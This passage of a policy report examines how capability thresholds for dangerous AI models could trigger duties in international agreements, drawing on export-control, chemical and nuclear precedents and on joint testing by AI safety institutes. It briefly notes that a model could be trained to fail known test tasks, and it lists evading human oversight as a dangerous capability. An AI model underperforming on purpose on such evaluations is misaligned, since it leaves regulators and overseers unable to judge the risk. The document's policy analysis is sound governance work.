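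The US government could rewrite this rule in a year because it didn't need other governments' consent, but Nvidia could redesign its products just as quickly. Nvidia went on to sell China another chip, the H20, which fell below the 2023 thresholds, and in April 2025 the government notified the company that it would need licences for that chip too. The thresholds still had some effect, since Chinese buyers got worse chips than they wanted. But a published threshold gives designers a target, and they will find whichever property the rule doesn't measure.

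### Chemicals and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for purifying water but is a chemical weapon when an army drops it on a town.

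Inspectors can't see intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. A laboratory can identify a listed chemical from a sample, and another laboratory can repeat the analysis. Members can amend the schedules without a new treaty. A recommended change takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise, the members' conference decides.

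A chemist can get around a list of controlled chemicals by altering a molecule. The nerve agents known as Novichoks had been missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules for years when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The convention's purpose test had banned their use as weapons all along, and the member states added them to the schedules the following year.

Nuclear safeguards depend on quantities of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors weigh containers, analyse samples and compare the results with a country's records.

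Even a measurement in kilograms has errors. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. Critics consider the 8 kg threshold too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The more dangerous way to evade the system is to keep material or equipment at an undeclared site, as Iraq did before 1991. States responded with a 1997 protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

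### Which of these features AI capabilities have

The table compares the features that helped these lines to last.

| | What officials measure | Whether another party can repeat it | Technical change | Who can update the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Calculated speed | Yes, from datasheets | Fast | Wassenaar members, by consensus |
| Missiles | Range and payload | Yes, with design data | Slow | MTCR members, by consensus |
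| AI chips | Calculated speed and area | Yes, with design data | Fast | The US government |
| Listed chemicals | Molecular structure | Yes, in a laboratory | Slow | Members of the convention |
| Nuclear material | Mass and composition | Yes, with access | Very slow | The IAEA |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | Success at tasks | Often for hacking, with difficulty for biology | Very fast | No international body yet |

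The case for a durable AI performance line is strongest for hacking, because two governments with the same weights can repeat each other's tests. They could agree on the test conditions, much as the MTCR fixes the fuel and flight path used to calculate a missile's range. Rapid change need not make the line unworkable, because the Wassenaar Arrangement has survived many revisions of its computer limits. States could create a similar body for AI tests. They could also back the list with a broad prohibition, so that a dangerous model would not automatically be acceptable if the tests missed it.

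One argument against using missile controls as a model for AI controls is that a missile's performance is easier to establish. Its range follows from its fuel, weight and engines, so an engineer with the design can calculate the maximum, but nobody can calculate a model's greatest capability from its weights. A developer who knows the test tasks can also train a model to fail them, whereas knowing how the MTCR defines range doesn't change how far a missile flies.

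Copying makes verification even harder. An inspector can find that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspecting that file won't show that anyone copied it.

The Congressional Research Service compares America's covered frontier models with the dual-use sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar lists. But any manufacturer can check a product against the Wassenaar limits, which isn't possible with the classified threshold for AI models.

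Training compute meets these standards better, but it has the weakness GAO found in the computer limits. When many harmless models exceed the threshold, officials will be under pressure to raise it without knowing whether all the newly exempt models are safe.

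## What capability designations could support in an international agreement

A conditional promise between states needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings a duty into force. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, a rocket's range and payload serve as the trigger. States that made promises about dangerous AI models could use a capability designation in the same way, if the designation met some demanding conditions.

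### What a trigger has to do

Both sides have to read the definition the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on an expert workshop, notes that "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon describes a real concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

A state that doesn't have the model must also be able to trust the test. If Alder's home government reports that Alder is harmless, a foreign government needs some way to check, because governments may want to protect their own companies. The trigger therefore has to be hard for both states and developers to game.

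The parties need a way to update the trigger without negotiating a new treaty. Checking models also must not spread the knowledge the agreement is meant to restrict, because a realistic hacking test can include working attacks and the weights are the developer's most valuable secret.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies when states should relax a limit on AI and finds that conditions that track the real risk are generally harder to verify. The same is true of conditions for imposing a limit. Training compute is easier to verify than a red team's successful attack, but it is much weaker evidence of danger.

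Experts have similarly mixed views. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. They disagreed about the role of compute, but most thought compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

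### What governments have agreed so far

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the closest thing to a common starting point. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of advanced models would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

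*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) reported that nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds.

Governments have not settled which capabilities count as dangerous. The ministers in Seoul gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Trump's order of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities. Alder, which is good at breaking into computer systems, would therefore interest American officials but fit neither Seoul example, while the virology model Cedar might fit the Seoul text but not the American order.

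Sixteen developers made separate commitments at Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting company policies as largely "if-then commitments". Amazon, for example, promises that if a model reaches a critical capability threshold, it will not release the model publicly without appropriate safeguards. States could use the same form, but while a company decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold, a state would have to convince other states that its finding is correct.

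### National texts that don't match

Chinese organisations have also set capability thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore both be familiar with the idea of a capability threshold.

Their governments' legal texts would be harder to reconcile. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. By contrast, in June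 the United States had treated foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export, even though the models ran on developer servers.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses another trigger. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems.

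Under these two drafts, a Chinese model could have a precursor trait that made it illegal in the United States, while China exempted it from export control because its weights were already public. Negotiators could agree on a short list of abilities and let each state keep stricter rules at home, without merging the two drafts. But they would have to decide whether the agreement covers remote access, published weights and models still in development, because the drafts differ on all three.

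### What happened when institutes tested the same model

Government institutes have some experience with joint testing. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean teams tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same sets of harmless questions.

On school mathematics, the American team got 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that their scores differed because their programs extracted the model's answers differently and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

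The American, Singaporean and British teams got different scores for the model on a reading test, and debugging could not remove the differences. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a treaty had set its threshold at 80, the model would have been above it in the United States and below it in the other two countries, even though no team had made a mistake.

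A larger exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Its nine participants did not include the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared human grades of the agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information with grades from two AI models. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one AI grader disagreed with the humans about pass or fail in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The AI graders were more lenient than the humans in most languages. These differences matter most in biology, where someone often has to judge a written plan.

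In the hacking part of the exercise, agents encountered faults in their practice computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, but the British institute later found that stronger models improved a great deal when the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. A token limit that is high enough for one generation of models can be far too low for the next, so a treaty body would have to review it often.

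The institutes have since agreed on some rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for testers to record the model's version and settings, whether its safeguards were on, and every prompt and answer. The network has ten members, including the United States, the EU and the UK but not China. The guidance doesn't cover interpreting results, red-teaming, uplift studies or the special problems of testing agents. Negotiators could adopt its record-keeping rules almost unchanged, but it wouldn't help them choose a passing score.

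### Duties that follow directly from a test result

In the simplest agreement, an institute tests an AI model, Alder, and if Alder breaks into at least 25 of 50 practice networks, its developer must take on the agreed duties. The test measures something close to the danger, and it works for small, efficient models as well as large ones.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues for common capability thresholds across companies. When thresholds are hard to compare, a company can adopt a weak one while claiming to be as safe as its rivals, which then feel pressure to weaken theirs to match. The paper proposes a minimum that every company must meet and a shared way of measuring it. States could use the same method in an international agreement.

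For hacking, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on expected harm:

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that one succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. Officials would then look for the test score at which models start to add more harm than the parties accept.

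Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. If restricting Alder to approved customers cut its added harm to a tenth, that harm would be only $25 million. Under a $100 million limit, the same weights would exceed the limit if the public could use them but not if only approved customers could. This may reflect the risk fairly, but foreign inspectors would have to monitor the developer's customer list as well as test the model.

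The inputs are also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes and success rates as illustrative, and the estimate they use for the yearly cost of cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number. For automated AI research, they would check whether progress had departed from its earlier trend instead of estimating harm.

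Test results also come late. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) accepts that capability would be the more direct basis for regulation, but worries that someone could steal a model's weights before a government learns what the model can do.

### Compute first, then a test

Belfield would use compute to decide which models to examine. A company planning a large training run would notify its government in advance and later share its test results. An international agency would certify national systems that met a common standard, and countries without a certified system couldn't import the most advanced AI chips.

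If such an agreement used the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, Alder's developer would have to give notice before training. Testers would examine Alder during and after training, and stronger duties would apply only if it crossed the capability threshold. The compute threshold could be rough because it would only be used to select models for testing.

Other authors want compute to trigger the restriction itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in monitored facilities.

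They choose compute because AI chips are expensive, specialised and therefore possible to track. But they estimate that gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so their limit would ban new models well below today's best. And since better methods would keep making small training runs more powerful, the coalition would also have to restrict some AI research. The compute limit would therefore depend on a rule about which research is dangerous, which is much harder to define.

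*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes using a compute threshold to trigger a pause, because tests for known dangers can't find unknown ones. Capability tests would have a supporting role in adjusting that threshold. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP once scored 70 on a broad set of tests, and a new model scores 70 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an expert panel might lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

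This is a sensible use for an imprecise test, because an error of a few points would slightly misplace the threshold rather than lead to a ruling against a particular model. Al Ramiah and colleagues still want a substantial safety margin. The panel would also need honest compute figures, which many developers keep secret. Each reduction in the threshold would bring more companies under the rule.

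### A list of developers

The parties could instead name companies in an annex and put duties on everything those companies develop. Before any training began, inspectors would know which companies to visit. As with national rules for whole companies, the duties would cover distilled and unreleased models but would do little about published weights. Belfield expects that if training keeps getting more expensive, international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies.

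The difficulty is deciding which companies to add to the list. A government would gladly add a rival's companies but might object to adding its own. If additions needed consensus, Alder's home government could keep Alder off the list for years.

The agreement could reduce this bargaining by automatically adding any developer whose model passed a stated capability test, along with the developer's affiliates. But a mistaken result would then burden the developer's whole business instead of one model.

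### Recognising each other's designations

Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own definition and accepts the other's designations. If the United States designated Alder under its classified test, the EU would apply its own duties for designated models even though it had not seen the test. States could update their methods without anyone else's approval.

This protects secrets well but relies heavily on trust. A government could leave its own companies' models undesignated, or designate a foreign competitor's model to keep it out of the market. Partners may not be able to check these decisions by testing the models themselves, since Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents sharing models with foreign governments.

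Two changes would make recognition more reliable. Each institute could test the same few open-weight models and show that its scores agree with the others' before its results count. States could also treat designations and clearances differently. They have little reason to doubt a government that designates a model from one of its own companies, but they should be able to ask for a retest if it clears the model.

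The table gives rough judgements of how the four designs meet the needs of a trigger.

| Trigger | Shared definition | Trust without the model | Main way to game it | Updating | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Hard, especially in biology | Low unless foreign testers take part | Making the model score badly | Frequent new tasks | High |
| Compute, then a test | Easy for compute, hard for the test | Fairly high for compute | Efficient or distilled models | Panel adjusts the figure | High only for models tested |
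| Listed developers | Easy | High | Unlisted companies and political bargaining | Adding names | Low until inspections |
| Mutual recognition | Not needed | Depends on trust in the other state | Governments protecting their companies | Each state acts alone | Low |

Screening models by compute and then testing those that qualify seems the best general design, because most countries could check compute and only a few models would need testing. It would still need a separate rule for specialised models such as Cedar. Countries could also recognise designations made by a model's home country, which would take little extra work.

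### One model, two results

A dispute over Alder shows what an agreement would have to settle. Suppose two states have agreed to designate any model that breaks into at least 100 of 200 practice networks. State A, where Alder's developer is based, reports that Alder broke into 92, while State B reports 114.

The institutes exchange logs, as the three teams did in 2024. State A had used a cloud service that stored Alder's weights in a less precise form to save memory. With the original weights, Alder gets into 96 networks. Six of State A's practice networks had failed to start properly, and after repairs Alder gets into three of them, for a total of 99. State B's grading program had counted five networks where Alder found a password but never got in, so State B's total falls to 109.

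The remaining difference is that State A allowed 2.5 million tokens per network and State B allowed 10 million. Unless the agreement sets the token limit, each government can honestly defend the result it prefers.

Suppose the agreement specifies 10 million tokens. State A repeats the test and gets 108. Both scores are now above 100, but with 200 independent tasks the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, or 14 networks. A score of 108 is compatible with a true success rate of about 47% to 61%.

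For any score from 87 to 113, the result therefore depends on the burden of proof. If the agreement covers every model unless testers are confident that it is below the line, it covers Alder, even on State A's score of 99. If testers must be confident that a model is above the line, the agreement does not cover Alder at 108 or 109, because the model would need to score 114. State B's first score would have been enough, so five grading errors would have changed the result.

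Negotiators would have to write down at least the following:

- **The model:** The parties need a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They also need to say whether safeguards are off and whether testers may train the model further.
- **The test:** The text should identify the version of the tasks, the grading method and what happens when a task breaks.
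- **The effort:** The text should fix the tools, attempts, token limit and time that testers get.
- **The burden of proof:** The text should say how confident testers must be, and in which direction.
- **The dispute:** The text should say who decides, by what date, and what the developer must do meanwhile.

The network's guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks to adjust the method and only the rest for the reported score, so that testers don't tailor their prompts to the final test. These percentages are a rule of thumb, but if the institutes followed them, they would need between about 670 and 1,000 tasks in total to have 200 for the score. If they had only 200 tasks and kept 50 for the score, the margin of error would be about 14 points.

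If Alder's developer had no duties while a dispute was pending, it could publish the weights and make the decision pointless. But blocking all release during every dispute would let State B use disputes to delay its rival's products. A reasonable compromise would require the developer to keep the weights secure and unpublished, but let customers continue using Alder on the developer's servers. These duties should expire after perhaps 60 days unless a joint panel extends them, because at the rate METR measures, models would improve about threefold during a six-month dispute.

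The institutes also have to run the test without revealing too much. State A could host the computers while State B's staff brought sealed tasks, with both sides present and neither allowed to take copies. In February 2026, the government network had not settled what evaluators should share. By July, Canada's institute had proposed "selective disclosure", which means publishing a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous data and jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Comparing models by perplexity, as OpenAI has suggested, would avoid dangerous test material but wouldn't show whether Alder could break into computer systems.

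### How much precision each obligation needs

How much these errors matter depends on what the designation requires. Suppose developers in the participating states release 40 advanced models a year, four of which exceed the danger threshold. A test catches 90% of those four and wrongly flags 15% of the other 36. On average, it flags 3.6 dangerous models and 5.4 harmless ones a year.

If the agreement only requires parties to notify other governments, they send about nine notices a year, of which five or six are unnecessary. If it requires them to withdraw the model from sale, it bans more harmless models than dangerous ones, and few governments would accept that for long.

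Notification can even rely on forecasts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that developers could state the capability level they expect a model to reach. They could also describe its data, such as whether it includes biological sequences. Even a badly wrong forecast could give a government time to prepare.

Sharing test results requires less precision still, because nobody has to decide whether the model passed. State A and State B could report their scores for Alder, along with the token limits, and a third government could judge what the results mean for its hospitals. A warning that Alder can exploit a particular kind of flaw is useful whether it scores 99 or 109.

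A duty to secure model weights can require new equipment and slow research, but a theft can't be undone, so it makes sense to accept false alarms and set the capability threshold low. A low threshold works for developers that already keep their weights private. But if a developer publishes its weights, a duty to keep them secret is a ban on release, and the threshold needs to be as precise as it would be for any other ban. The duty would also fall disproportionately on Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open-weight models. Countries might agree more easily to a short delay before publication, with a second test, than to an indefinite duty.

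A ban on training would have to be based on compute or forecasts of capability, since there would be no model to test yet. A ban on release is more feasible when a model is far above the capability threshold. If both institutes watched a model repeatedly break into well-defended systems, they wouldn't need to agree on its exact score.

Capability designations seem good enough now to support notices and shared results about hacking, and protection for weights that a developer already keeps private. In biology, they could support notices based on warning signs, but the evidence is too weak for an agreed threshold meant to measure real uplift.

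### Objections from both sides

People who want firm limits can object that notices don't stop anything. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. If they are right, an agreement that only produced notices about increasingly dangerous models would be a serious failure.

A modest agreement could still build the institutes, records and inspection practices that a stricter one would need, and Scher and colleagues themselves describe a plan that begins with smaller steps. But it might let leaders claim they had dealt with the problem, and it would give no warning of the unknown dangers that worry Al Ramiah and colleagues.

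Governments that distrust any limits worry instead that rivals will learn from a notice what a company is building, and that foreign spies will learn from a high hacking score whose weights are worth stealing. The parties could send less detail, or delay the notice until the developer has secured the weights, but a late or vague warning helps defenders less.

States also want to be able to leave. Finke warns that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. For a limit on training compute, he recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built major AI data centre so far took to construct. By METR's estimate, the length of the tasks AI can finish would more than double in those four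 months. Leaving an agreement about notices would do less immediate damage, because the other parties would lose information but wouldn't suddenly face a rival free of a training ban.

Companies may also fear that a harmless notice will become a reason to restrict them, as happened when the United States used export law against Anthropic soon after creating a voluntary testing process. The agreement could forbid governments from basing a ban on a notice alone. Governments would probably insist on an exception for emergencies and would then have to agree on how strong the evidence of an emergency must be.
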